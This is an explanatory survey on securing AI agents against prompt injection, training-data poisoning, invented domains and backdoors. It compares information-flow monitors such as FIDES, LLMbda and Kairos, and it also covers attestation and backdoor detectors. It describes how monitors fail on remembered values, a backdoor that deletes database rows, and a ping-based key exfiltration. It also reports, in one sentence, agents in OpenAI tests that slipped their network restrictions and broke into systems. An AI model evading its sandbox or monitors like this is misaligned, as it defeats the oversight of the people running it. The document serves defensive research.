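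Search makes a much bigger difference for download commands than it did for scams. In tests with Cursor CLI, a coding assistant, Spira and colleagues found that 93.4% of download commands were right when the assistant searched first, and 99.1% were wrong when it didn't. A search can find a popular project's real page, whereas pump.fun had no official interface to find. But the assistant skipped the search in 32% of these runs, and whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request, so a designer who relies on search has to make it compulsory.

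Models invent web domains in the same way. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports a small 2025 test in which a model gave 131 login addresses for 50 brands. The brands did not control 34% of the addresses, and most of those were unregistered or inactive. *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a much larger test. Two small, cheap models answered roughly 685,000 questions about 913 brands, and their answers included about 250,000 invented domains that nobody had registered. The company sells protection against such inventions, and the team wrote the questions to provoke them, so the total does not show how often models invent domains in ordinary use.

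Unit 42 then monitored the riskiest names. Attackers registered some of them 18 to 51 days after the team had predicted it, in one case for a phishing kit. The team reports that both models came out before anyone registered the malicious domains, so the models can't have learned them from live scam sites. The attackers didn't necessarily get the names by questioning a model, since people who want a convincing fake address may well think of the same ones.

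### Falsehoods published for training crawls

Deliberate seeding is harder to demonstrate outside the laboratory because it requires showing what the publisher intended. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents the training of an open model, the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to get into training data than to reach human readers. An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated its false stories in about a third of their answers. TildeOpen's developers responded by excluding the network's domains from their training data.

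The audit does not prove that the stories came from the weights, since chatbots can also find articles through search. The cause is also disputed. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) cites a study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues whose title attributes such answers to "information gaps, not manipulation". Gaps and manipulation can both contribute, because a planted story is most likely to be repeated where nobody has published a true one. The fake trading service benefited from the same kind of gap.

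Controlled experiments show that seeding false claims can work, whatever the Pravda network intended. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which replacing 0.001% of the medical training text with misinformation made a model's answers measurably more harmful, but standard benchmarks did not detect the change. False claims may also survive data cleaning better than backdoors do. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the odd strings used in some other attacks but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

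A planted claim can affect an agent's decisions even when the model answers a direct question correctly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, 1,000 for each city, and trained matching models on true ones. In direct comparisons of the two cities, the poisoned models favoured the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game, the models then answered yes-or-no questions about the capital, and a fixed rule turned seven answers into a choice of city. The false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with the matching ones.

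The opposite mismatch also occurred. With 500 false statements for each city, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one. A reviewer who asks a model for an address and gets the right one therefore learns less than it seems about what the model will do during a task.

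Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, and police charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After a model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 answers presented the arson arrests as fact, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that never mentioned arson. Answers sometimes repeated the story without the false number, so a check for the number alone would miss them. The posts made up 1.76% of a short training run, a far higher share than a web campaign could expect to reach in a full training set.

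### One label for seeded, absorbed and invented values

It is hard to tell from a model's output which of these things happened. Chen and colleagues found that all four of their earlier models had produced the same 2,029 malicious domains, and took this as a sign that the models had learned them from the same public web. But many of their requests named the scam address. Models can also agree on names that don't exist, as the five models in the package test did on 104 of them. Agreement can arise because the models were trained on the same pages or because they learned the same naming patterns. Dates sometimes settle the question, as they did for Unit 42, but only if the domain is newer than the model.

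Suppose the agent recalls a wrong address for Ostrey. A scammer may have planted it in web comments, a crawl may have picked it up from a phishing page aimed at Ostrey's customers, or the model may have made it up by adding a common ending to the company's name. The monitor can detect only that the model wrote the address from memory, so in all three cases it gives the address the label of the weights, the same label it would give the correct address.

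A complete record of the training data would solve only part of this. It could trace a seeded or absorbed address to a hostile page, but it would show no source for an address the model invented. Since no attacker influenced the invented address, its correct integrity label would be "trusted". If a stranger registers that address the next day, the value and its history stay the same, but the upload now sends the user's expense file to the stranger. The same can happen with an address the model learned correctly if the owner lets it expire.

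## Labelling the model trusted, and what vetting can support

If the weights have the label T, the monitor allows the upload no matter where the remembered address came from. Published designs often give the weights this label anyway, usually in one line of the threat model, the part of a paper that sets out what an attacker can and can't do.

Costa and colleagues trust the model as part of the agent's configuration. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, make the same assumption for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, trusting "the agent's implementation and model parameters". Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, puts the core model weights in the trusted computing base.

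Yet Dehghantanha also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking, and lists attackers who poison a model during development. The two positions are compatible because putting the weights in the trusted computing base means that the design depends on them, but is not evidence that they are safe.

### How FIDES labels a remembered address

Costa and colleagues built a planner called FIDES. A planner is the part of an agent that manages calls to the model and the tools. FIDES labels each message in the conversation and, separately, each argument of a tool call.

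Storing untrusted tool results in variables lets the conversation stay trusted. When the model proposes a tool call, the call takes the label of the message it appears in, and so does every argument the model wrote out in full. An argument that names a variable takes the label of the stored value instead, so a trusted call can have an untrusted argument.

The paper's standard policy is the strict one, which checks the labels of both the call and its arguments. In their tests, Costa and colleagues used a looser policy for most tools, including the one that sends money. The looser policy checks only the call's label. The table shows the result of applying each policy to the upload to Ostrey.

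| How the address reaches the upload call | Label of the call | Label of the address | Strict policy | Looser policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | T | T | Allowed | Allowed |
| The model passes on a variable holding an address from a web page | T | U | Blocked | Allowed |
| The model reads the web page itself, then writes the address | U | U | Blocked | Blocked |
| The model writes it from memory in a clean conversation | T | T | Allowed | Allowed |

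Checking the arguments as well as the call catches the address from the web page but not the one the model remembered, because that one has the same labels as an address the user typed.

FIDES discourages guessing with a system message that tells the model not to invent email addresses, and to find them in the context or search for them with a tool. But the monitor doesn't enforce this, and the model sometimes guesses anyway. In some travel tasks, a simpler version of the planner recommended a highly rated hotel without seeing the ratings. The benchmark counted this as a success because the guess was right.

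Microsoft offers FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework. According to the documentation, tool output without a label counts as untrusted by default, so a forgotten label causes a block instead of a leak. Any other content without a label counts as trusted by default. Neither default accounts for the model's training data.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. AgentDojo tests security by hiding an attacker's instructions in the data that tools return. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, a plain agent loop carried out the attacker's instructions 152 times and FIDES 21 times. With the checks on, neither carried out any. These counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored.

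The checks cost a good deal of usefulness, as the share of tasks completed without any attack shows.

| Model and agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, plain agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1, plain agent, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
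| o1, plain agent, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1, FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES with o1 completed about 61% of tasks, 16 percentage points more than the plain agent under the same checks but 23 fewer than the plain agent with no protection. o1 used the variables much better than GPT-4o did, and both models date from 2024, so a current model might narrow the gap further. Some of the gap will remain because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids.

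Every attack in these tests arrived through a tool, so the result of zero applies only to prompt injection. The tests didn't include a model with anything planted in its weights.

### What noninterference guarantees

A benchmark can only include attacks that somebody thought of. Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee against every possible untrusted input, so they proved a theorem about all programs written in LLMbda, their programming language for agents. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

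In LLMbda, the conversation with the model has a label of its own. Sending a message joins the message's label to it. When the model responds, the response takes the conversation's label, and any code in the response runs under that label too. A program that asks for Ostrey's address would go through these steps:

1. The program clears the conversation, which resets its label to T.
2. It sends a question that the developer wrote. The question is trusted, so the conversation stays at T.
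3. The model answers from its weights, and the address takes the conversation's label, T.
4. The upload tool checks that the address is trusted. It is, so the upload goes ahead.

The theorem concerns a property called noninterference. Write P(M, s, u) for the trusted part of the result when a program P runs with model M on trusted inputs s and untrusted inputs u. Noninterference means that

P(M, s, u) = P(M, s, u′) for every M, s, u and u′

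If the model and the trusted inputs stay fixed, an attacker who replaces all the untrusted inputs cannot change the trusted results.

The full theorem is slightly weaker because models choose their words partly at random and programs don't always finish. The equality is therefore between the probabilities of each result, and an attacker's text may still change whether a run finishes. Garby and colleagues show that the distance between the two sets of probabilities, measured as half the sum of the differences, is at most the average of the two rates of unfinished runs. If 4% of runs don't finish with one input and all runs finish with the other, the distance is at most 0.02.

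Costa and colleagues prove a weaker result for FIDES. Their theorem rules out direct flows of secret data to places an outsider can see, but an outsider could still learn something from which tools the agent chooses to call. They considered full noninterference too restrictive for a practical agent.

### A poisoned model that satisfies the theorem

Suppose that model M recalls Ostrey's real address, A. Model M′ is identical except that poisoned training text has taught it a scammer's address, B. The four-step program never uses its untrusted inputs, so

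P(M, s, u) = P(M, s, u′) = A  
P(M′, s, u) = P(M′, s, u′) = B

The noninterference theorem holds for both the clean model and the poisoned one, even though the poisoned one sends the expense file to the scammer. Noninterference compares two runs of the same model, so it doesn't cover this attacker's influence, which lies in the difference between the two models.

A theorem that covered this attacker would have to count training as part of the program. Let z be the attacker's contribution to the training data, and M(z) the model that results. The requirement would then be

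P(M(z), s, u) = P(M(z′), s, u′) for every z, z′, u and u′

The four-step program fails this test because a different z changes A into B. When training is included, z is another untrusted input, so the remembered address should be labelled U.

Garby and colleagues write that "a fully compromised model's plan" has no authority beyond the trusted tools, provided the plan contains no endorsements. This is correct, but it helps less than it seems to, because the scammer's address has the label T and so passes every label check on the plan.

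The theorem gives stronger protection for secrets. If the expense file is labelled secret and a tool accepts only public data, no model, however badly poisoned, can send the file through that tool. But the upload tool exists to send private files to a bookkeeper, so it has to accept them, and the address determines who receives them.

Choudhary and colleagues prove a theorem with the same gap. Their system hides the untrusted parts of the screen, such as customer reviews and advertisements. Before each action, the model writes a short program that fixes which queries the system may run on the hidden parts and how it may use the results. The theorem covers every change an attacker could make to the hidden parts, but it assumes that everything else, including the model, stays fixed. If the model writes a scammer's address into the program from memory, it does so before the system processes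 any untrusted content.

### When the model decides what else to trust

A system may also let a trusted model raise the labels of other data. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and let its model include endorsements, which raise labels, in the programs it writes. The model writes these programs before it sees any outside data, so an instruction injected into that data can't make it add an endorsement.

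With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, three on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. CaMeL, an earlier defence in which the model also writes a program before it sees outside data, completed 32 with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

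Endorsement accounts for part of this usefulness. When Garby and colleagues removed it, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. But a planted behaviour could include an endorsement as easily as an address, and by default the model can endorse any value. Garby and colleagues suggest that the surrounding program should restrict endorsements or test them first. A designer who trusts the weights has a particular reason to do this, because otherwise one planted behaviour could remove the label from every untrusted value in a task.

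### The case for trusting the weights

Prompt injection is easier than poisoning pretraining data. Dehghantanha describes its preconditions as minimal, since the attacker only needs to send input or publish something the agent will read. The attacker can see the result within minutes and try again with different wording. Someone who poisons pretraining data has to get text into the crawl and past the filters, wait for a developer to train a model on it, and hope that the behaviour survives post-training.

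Prompt injection is probably also more common. Microsoft notes that it ranks first in the security organisation OWASP's well-known list of the top ten risks for language model applications. The list doesn't count incidents, though, and poisoning would be harder to notice. Still, a designer with limited time has good reason to deal with prompt injection first.

The assumption also lets agents do their work. Choudhary and colleagues tested their system on 400 website tasks with three recent models, repeating each task five times. It completed 53.55% of the runs, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for a version of CaMeL adapted to computer use. It took about three times as long as the unprotected agent. None of the runs included attacks. A rule that labelled everything the model writes U and then required T would have blocked all of this work.

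These papers state the assumption openly, so a reviewer can see it and object, but the line is easy to miss. In some of these runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the programs while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 located buttons and fields on the screen. "Model parameters" then refers to two sets of weights, each with its own training data and suppliers.

The argument from cost is weaker than it appears because it compares attacks on an agent with no defences. Once a monitor blocks prompt injection, attackers will look for the next easiest route, and some of the remaining routes are easy. For example, an attacker can register a package name that models tend to invent, which is free and requires no access to training data. This works because the monitor treats what the model recalls as trusted.

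Trusting the weights is therefore a sensible starting point for an agent that would otherwise have no protection from prompt injection. It is harder to defend for an agent that often fills in addresses, package names or commands from memory, and the designer of such an agent needs evidence about the weights.

Using that evidence to justify the label T amounts to endorsing the weights. Costa and colleagues mention a similar step for documents, in which a system raises a document from U to T after a prompt-injection classifier passes it. They warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee, and the same warning applies to tests of a model.

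### Signatures and attestation

A developer can sign a model by computing a digest, a short fingerprint of the weights file that changes if any weight changes, and signing that digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file came from that developer and that nobody has altered it since.

A signature covers a file, and hardware attestation extends the check to a running service. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system built on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs that shield their memory from the company running the data centre. Omega computes digests of the agent's code, the model and any adapter (a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model), and combines them into a report that the user can verify. It also keeps a log that reveals tampering and links each of the agent's actions to the input,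 context and policy behind it.

This stops a data centre operator from secretly replacing the model with a backdoored copy or adding an adapter that nobody approved. But Bodea and colleagues treat a model as untrusted only until Omega has measured it. After that, they assume it behaves "according to its attested measurement". Poisoned weights also have a valid measurement, because a digest can show that two sets of weights are identical but not what they learned. If the developer trained on poisoned text without knowing it, their signature is genuine too.

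Attestation is more useful alongside tests of the model's behaviour. A test result applies to one set of weights, and the provider of a rented model may update those weights without changing the model's name. If the provider offers attestation, the designer can record the digest of the model they tested and refuse to run any other. Without attestation, the designer may be relying on a test of a model that is no longer in use.

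### Detecting a backdoor from behaviour

Scans for a trigger need access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a model rarely have. Other detectors monitor what the agent does.

Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, tested whether a behavioural backdoor detector trained on one model works on others. Sanna collected 1,198 records of agents at work, about 200 from each of six models, half of them with a backdoor active. Sanna reduced each record to 51 measurements, such as how long the steps took, how many files the agent read and how much data it sent out, and trained a classifier to separate normal records from backdoored ones.

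| How the detector learned | Accuracy on records from the same model | Accuracy on records from other models |
|---|---|---|
| From one model | 92.7% | 49.2% |
| From all six models together | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| From all six, with the model's name as an extra input | 90.6% | 90.6% |

Half the records were normal, so an accuracy of 49.2% is no better than guessing. Sanna recommends giving the detector the model's name, but most of the improvement came from training on all six models. Adding the name raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, or about two records in a test set of roughly 240. In the last two rows, the detector was trained on examples from every model in the test, so those figures don't show that it would work on a new model.

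Even 90% accuracy produces many false alarms when backdoors are rare. Sanna gives the example of 10,000 sessions a day, 100 of them with an active backdoor. The detector would miss about 7 of the 100 and flag about 703 harmless sessions, so only about 12% of its alarms would be real.

The larger problem for a designer who wants to vet weights is that Sanna did not alter any in this study, which explicitly excludes direct tampering with weights. Sanna imitated data poisoning by putting three to five malicious examples in the agent's context, and produced the other backdoors by swapping in tools that leaked data. The study also assumes that the attacker does not try to avoid the detector, and some of the timing measurements may reflect differences between the providers' computers.

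Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, did test backdoors in the weights. They fine-tuned models on data in which half the examples were poisoned. One backdoor made a database agent delete rows when a request contained the word "update". Their defence, ReAgent, uses the suspect model to check itself in two ways:

- At each step, the model compares the action with the reasoning it wrote just before. A mismatch suggests that the backdoor changed the action alone.
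- At the end of the task, the model reads back its reasoning and reconstructs what the user must have asked for. If this differs from the real request, the backdoor may have changed the reasoning as well.

In one database attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo, ReAgent cut the attacker's success rate to 4%. The rate stayed above 90% with the other defences Li and colleagues tried, including pruning, which removes weights close to zero in the hope of removing the backdoor too. The models are old, and a more capable one might write more convincing reasoning for a harmful action, or might be better at spotting it. The second check also runs only after the task is finished, which is too late to stop an irreversible action.

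Neither method is well suited to detecting a wrong address that the model remembers. If a poisoned model sends the expense file to the scammer, it makes one upload of normal size at normal speed, so Sanna's measurements would barely change. The model's reasoning would be that it needs to upload the file to Ostrey at address B, and its action would match. ReAgent would correctly reconstruct the user's request from that reasoning. Only the address is wrong, and a checker can't detect that without the right one. A model that checks itself would get the address from the same weights that supplied the wrong one.

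A clean result from these detectors is therefore some evidence against crude backdoors, such as one that reads dozens of files or deletes a table. It provides very little evidence about whether the model has learned false facts.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

A reviewer with access to the training data could try to find out where an answer came from, most simply by searching for the exact text. This works well for addresses and commands, which are distinctive and have to be exactly right to work. For example, a reviewer could search for the address the model gave for Ostrey and see which sites published it. Finding it on the company's own pages and in several independent directories would be reassuring, but if it appears only in comments on unrelated blogs, somebody may have planted it.

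Anyone can run such a search for a model trained on an open dataset like Dolma 3, but customers of most frontier models can't search the training data. The search also finds only matching text, so it would miss an address the model pieced together from parts.

A second method asks how much each training document contributed to an answer. For a document d in the training data D, its influence on an answer a to a question q is

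influence(d) = log p(a | q, D) − log p(a | q, D without d)

The first term is the log of the probability that a model trained on all the data gives the answer, and the second is the same for a model trained without document d. A large positive difference means d made the answer much more likely. Retraining a large model once for every document would take too much compute, so practical methods estimate the difference from the model trained on all the data.

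This measure is particularly weak against poisoning because an attacker normally plants many similar documents. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor. If a model is trained on 250 documents with the same message, removing one probably changes very little, so each has a small influence even though together they cause the behaviour. A reviewer would have to group similar documents and measure the influence of each group.

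Both methods also start from a particular answer. They can help explain a suspicious address someone has already noticed, or check an important one before an agent uses it. They can't certify the weights as a whole, because nobody can list everything a model might recall.

### Testing the addresses an agent needs

A designer could instead run the agent on realistic tasks and compare the addresses it recalls with a verified list. The tasks should resemble the agent's real work, since Tian and Rizoiu found that a model can answer a direct question correctly and still act on a false belief. If n independent runs produce no wrong address, the designer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n, or below 1% for 300 runs.

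The estimate holds only for the weights that the designer tested and for requests like those in the test. It also can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger never came up. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the more effective trigger was a company name in a file path, which a test on invented files could easily leave out.

The comparison also requires a verified list of correct addresses. A designer who has one can put it in the agent's configuration, where each address gets the label T because a person checked it. The agent then no longer needs to recall any of them.

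## Labelling the model untrusted, and what then still works

A designer who can't establish that the weights are clean can build an agent whose security doesn't depend on them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends this approach and compares it with how an operating system treats programs. A program has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection, and the kernel checks whether the program has permission. The kernel's designers assume that a program may be hostile and may send any request, including malformed ones meant to take over the kernel.

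In an agent, the model corresponds to the program and the monitor to the kernel. The argument doesn't depend on whether the weights contain a backdoor, so it should apply equally to a clean model, a poisoned one and one that simply makes mistakes. The monitor can block a forbidden action without anyone having to work out why the model proposed it.

### What the comparison with operating systems requires

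The paper takes five principles from older computer systems:

- **Least privilege:** each component gets only the permissions its task needs. An agent that files expenses may need an upload tool, but it doesn't need a general command line.
- **Tamper resistance:** an attacker can't alter the monitor, the policy or any other part of the trusted computing base.
- **Complete mediation:** every request goes through the monitor, and there is no way around it.
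- **Secure information flow:** the system controls where data may go after the agent has read it, including by indirect routes.
- **The human weak link:** users approve things they don't understand, and administrators and developers make mistakes, so the design has to allow for both.

Complete mediation is hard to achieve. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running "ping", which tests a connection to another computer. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in the name of the computer to ping. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around their network restrictions through a shared package service, which passed their requests on to the internet. With no outside attacker directing them,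 they then broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The monitor also has to be an ordinary program. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that a rule in the prompt isn't enough because the model reads it together with the hostile text, which can override the rule. A second model isn't enough either. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that if such a monitor correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the other 1%.

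The comparison works less well for the policy. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list its permissions in advance, but an agent's job changes with each request. In one example from the same paper, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent should be able to write in one comment box and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change while untrusted text may already be in the context. Nobody has a reliable way to turn such requests into exact rules, and enforcing the wrong rule perfectly gives little protection. For the expense file, a monitor can't enforce a rule that allows uploads "to the user's bookkeeper" if it doesn't have Ostrey's address.

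### Distrusting the model's actions or its words

Calling a model untrusted can mean distrusting it as an actor or as a source. A designer who distrusts it as an actor has a monitor check everything it tries to do, so that the security guarantee doesn't rely on the model's good behaviour. A designer who distrusts it as a source labels every value it writes U unless something outside the model gives grounds to trust that value. These meanings are often confused, but a design can distrust the model as an actor without distrusting it as a source. FIDES checks every tool call, but its guarantee still depends on the model's weights.

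Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system that distrusts only the actor. Each session starts with a signed record of what the agent may do, and nothing the model writes can add to it. A program outside the model then runs six checks on every proposed action:

1. The agent making the request has a verified identity.
2. The action is within the agent's permissions and budget, and doesn't form a forbidden combination with earlier actions.
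3. The request belongs to the current task and can't be a replay from another one.
4. A high-impact action has a valid approval.
5. The system can record the action in its log.
6. The action fits the task the user declared.

The ban on combinations covers cases where each action is harmless alone. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential documents and to send email, but not both in one session.

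None of these checks covers where a value came from, and Muruaga leaves the checking of individual tool inputs to other systems. Yet Wang and colleagues note that a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its inputs come from untrusted or wrongly generated values. This could happen with the expense upload. Reading a private file and then sending it outside is a typical forbidden pair of actions, but the user asked for exactly that. The declared task therefore has to authorise both actions, which lifts the ban on the pair for the session. The file then goes to whatever address the model wrote, unless the permissions list the allowed destinations or the upload is risky enough to need approval.

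Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo by having software insert the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the model had been fully compromised. The checks cut the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions and from 90.5% to 12.1% for other manipulation. This is good evidence that the checks protect against a backdoor that produces a fixed hostile action, because the result doesn't depend on why the action appears. But the inserted calls followed a script, while a real attacker could spread an attack over many steps.

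The protection also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the system blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks, but 39.9% got through when Muruaga removed one pair from the list. With the complete list, 60.4% of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm still succeeded, because each needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. The checks reduced task completion on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody did.

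*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) goes further and gives the agent no credentials. Its system, for agents that manage servers and other infrastructure, turns each action the agent proposes into a contract that states the target, the conditions and how to undo the change. It ties the contract to evidence such as monitoring data and incident tickets. Depending on the risk, the contract needs a policy check, votes from independent validators or signatures from people. If it passes, the system issues a signed certificate. A separate program, the broker, checks the certificate, makes sure that conditions haven't changed, and carries out the action with its own credentials.

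He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 sample contracts, each submitted five times, and report an unsafe admission rate of 0.4%. The test ran on one workstation with simulated targets, so it mainly shows that the design is feasible. The certificate would guarantee that the expense file goes to the address in the contract. If the model had written a scammer's address there and no policy or evidence contradicted it, the certificate would still be valid, and the file would go to the scammer. He and Yu acknowledge that false evidence from an authorised source remains a risk.

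### A trusted set that the agent can't enlarge

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents Kairos, a monitor that also treats the model as an untrusted source. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the real one. At the boundary, the monitor handles every file change and network request that would take effect outside. Whether the agent uses a tool or writes a script, the monitor receives the same operations.

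The monitor keeps a set of trusted values. At the start, this set, T₀, contains the values in the operator's policy and, if the policy trusts the user's request, the values in that request. The set then changes as follows:

Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ∪ {vᵢ} if event i brings in content vᵢ from a trusted source  
Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Reading an untrusted web page adds nothing to the set, and neither does anything the agent writes.

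When the agent proposes an action, the monitor looks at the values that steer it, such as the destination, the recipient or the command. A steering value x passes if

norm(x) = norm(t) for some t in Tᵢ₋₁

where norm changes a value to lower case and removes its spaces. The monitor also checks that any sensitive data is cleared for the destination. If both checks pass, it releases the action. It refuses actions that an explicit rule forbids and defers everything else to an oracle, which can be a person, another program or a language model.

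The table shows what would happen to the upload, assuming that the policy trusts the user's request and clears the file for the bookkeeper.

| How the model produced the address | Match in the trusted set | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it from the user's request | Yes | Release |
| Copied it but changed the capital letters | Yes | Release |
| Rewrote it, because the user had spelled out "dot" as a word | No | Defer |
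| Copied it from an untrusted web page | No | Defer |
| Recalled it, and no trusted source contains it | No | Defer |
| Recalled it, and a trusted source contains the same address | Yes | Release |

An address from memory is treated like one from a stranger's web page, so the agent gains nothing by guessing instead of checking. Hempel and colleagues state that the monitor defers an action steered by a value without a trusted source, even if the agent produced the value itself. The action in the last row is allowed because a trusted source has supplied the same address. But the set doesn't record what each value was for. If the user's request mentions both Ostrey's address and a client's, the agent could send the expense file to the client and still pass the matching test.

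Hempel and colleagues require a file to take the combined label of everything the agent read before writing it, so that the agent can't hide a value's origin by saving it and reading it back. Suppose the agent has read only trusted material and writes an address from memory into a file. Taken literally, the rule makes the file trusted, and reading it back would add the address to the trusted set. That contradicts the principle that nothing the agent writes can enlarge the set. A designer who copies this scheme should therefore count the model's weights as something the agent has read, and label them U.

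### Holding an action until there is more evidence

Kairos lets the agent keep working while most deferred actions await the oracle's decision. It applies a deferred file change to a copy that only the agent can see, and it holds back an outgoing request while giving the agent a placeholder reply. The oracle decides before anything becomes irreversible. A request that fetches content can't wait, so the oracle decides on it right away, before the monitor sends it.

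Hempel and colleagues illustrate the benefit of waiting with a setup guide that tells an agent to install a script. The script runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code, and many legitimate guides ask for this. The monitor holds the change, the agent continues, and the script runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, which gives the oracle a good reason to discard the script. Waiting would help less with a wrong address for Ostrey, because the file can be sent without anything suspicious happening first.

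Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the oracle.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos with its oracle | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos refusing every deferred action | About the same as with the oracle | 42.7% | 34.7% |

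The researchers ran each configuration once, so the small lead over the undefended agent on tasks without attacks may be due to chance. Because the benchmark only simulates its tools, the researchers used an adapter to pass its tool calls to the monitor's decision rules. These runs therefore did not test the virtual machine's boundary.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, 1.7% of attacks succeeded with the defence and 37.8% without it. But the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%, partly because later steps depended on actions the monitor was still holding. In a third test, an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds to get past the defence, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks were on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the oracle treated the attacker's text in the document as the user's wishes.

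These attacks were all prompt injections, and the guarantee is narrower for a poisoned model. Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent may follow an attacker's instructions completely but doesn't deliberately disguise values. The monitor finds sensitive data by looking for the same text, so it could miss a secret key that the agent encoded before sending. Disguise helps less with addresses, since a hostile address would still have to match a trusted one. If the agent does disguise values, Kairos still guarantees that every outside effect passes through the monitor and that nothing takes effect before the monitor releases it, but not that the monitor releases the right things.

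### The cost of ignoring what the model knows

An agent relies on its model's knowledge for more than addresses. Users who ask a coding agent to run the tests usually don't say which command to use, and those who ask for a new script rarely name the file. If the model's knowledge is always treated as untrusted, the agent needs someone else's approval to choose either.

Labelling the model untrusted stops an agent from completing some tasks, and the best available indication of how many comes from the version of Kairos that refuses every deferred action. It completed half as many tasks as the version with an oracle. That figure covers values from untrusted tool results as well as values the model supplied itself, so it doesn't isolate the effect of distrusting recall. The virtual machine boundary reduces the loss for coding agents, because they can run any command inside the machine and the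 monitor only has to check effects that would leave it.

Some of the missing values have a source that the designer forgot to include. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched each tool input value on three benchmarks with the text it could have come from. On one benchmark, 185 of the 1,719 correct values were defaults that the user hadn't mentioned but the tool's description supplied. If the developer wrote that description, the monitor can treat its defaults as trusted.

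Other correct values matched no text at all. On FinTrace, a benchmark of financial queries, 45% of the values without a source were correct, compared with 97.5% of those visible in the dialogue. The researchers created half of the tool calls by deliberately changing one value, so these percentages don't show how often such values are correct in ordinary use. Still, a missing source is weak evidence of a mistake, and a monitor that refused every value without one would block a lot of correct work.

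*Agent-Sentry* (2026) is similarly strict and treats a value as adversarial if its recorded source doesn't match the user's prompt or any tool call. However, it also counts how many untrusted steps a value has passed through, and a value with no recorded source scores zero. Recalled text would therefore appear safe on that measure alone, so a designer has to record its source as "unknown" instead of leaving it blank. A less restrictive option is to be strict only about some inputs. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives a low-trust label to authority-bearing arguments whose source is unclear.

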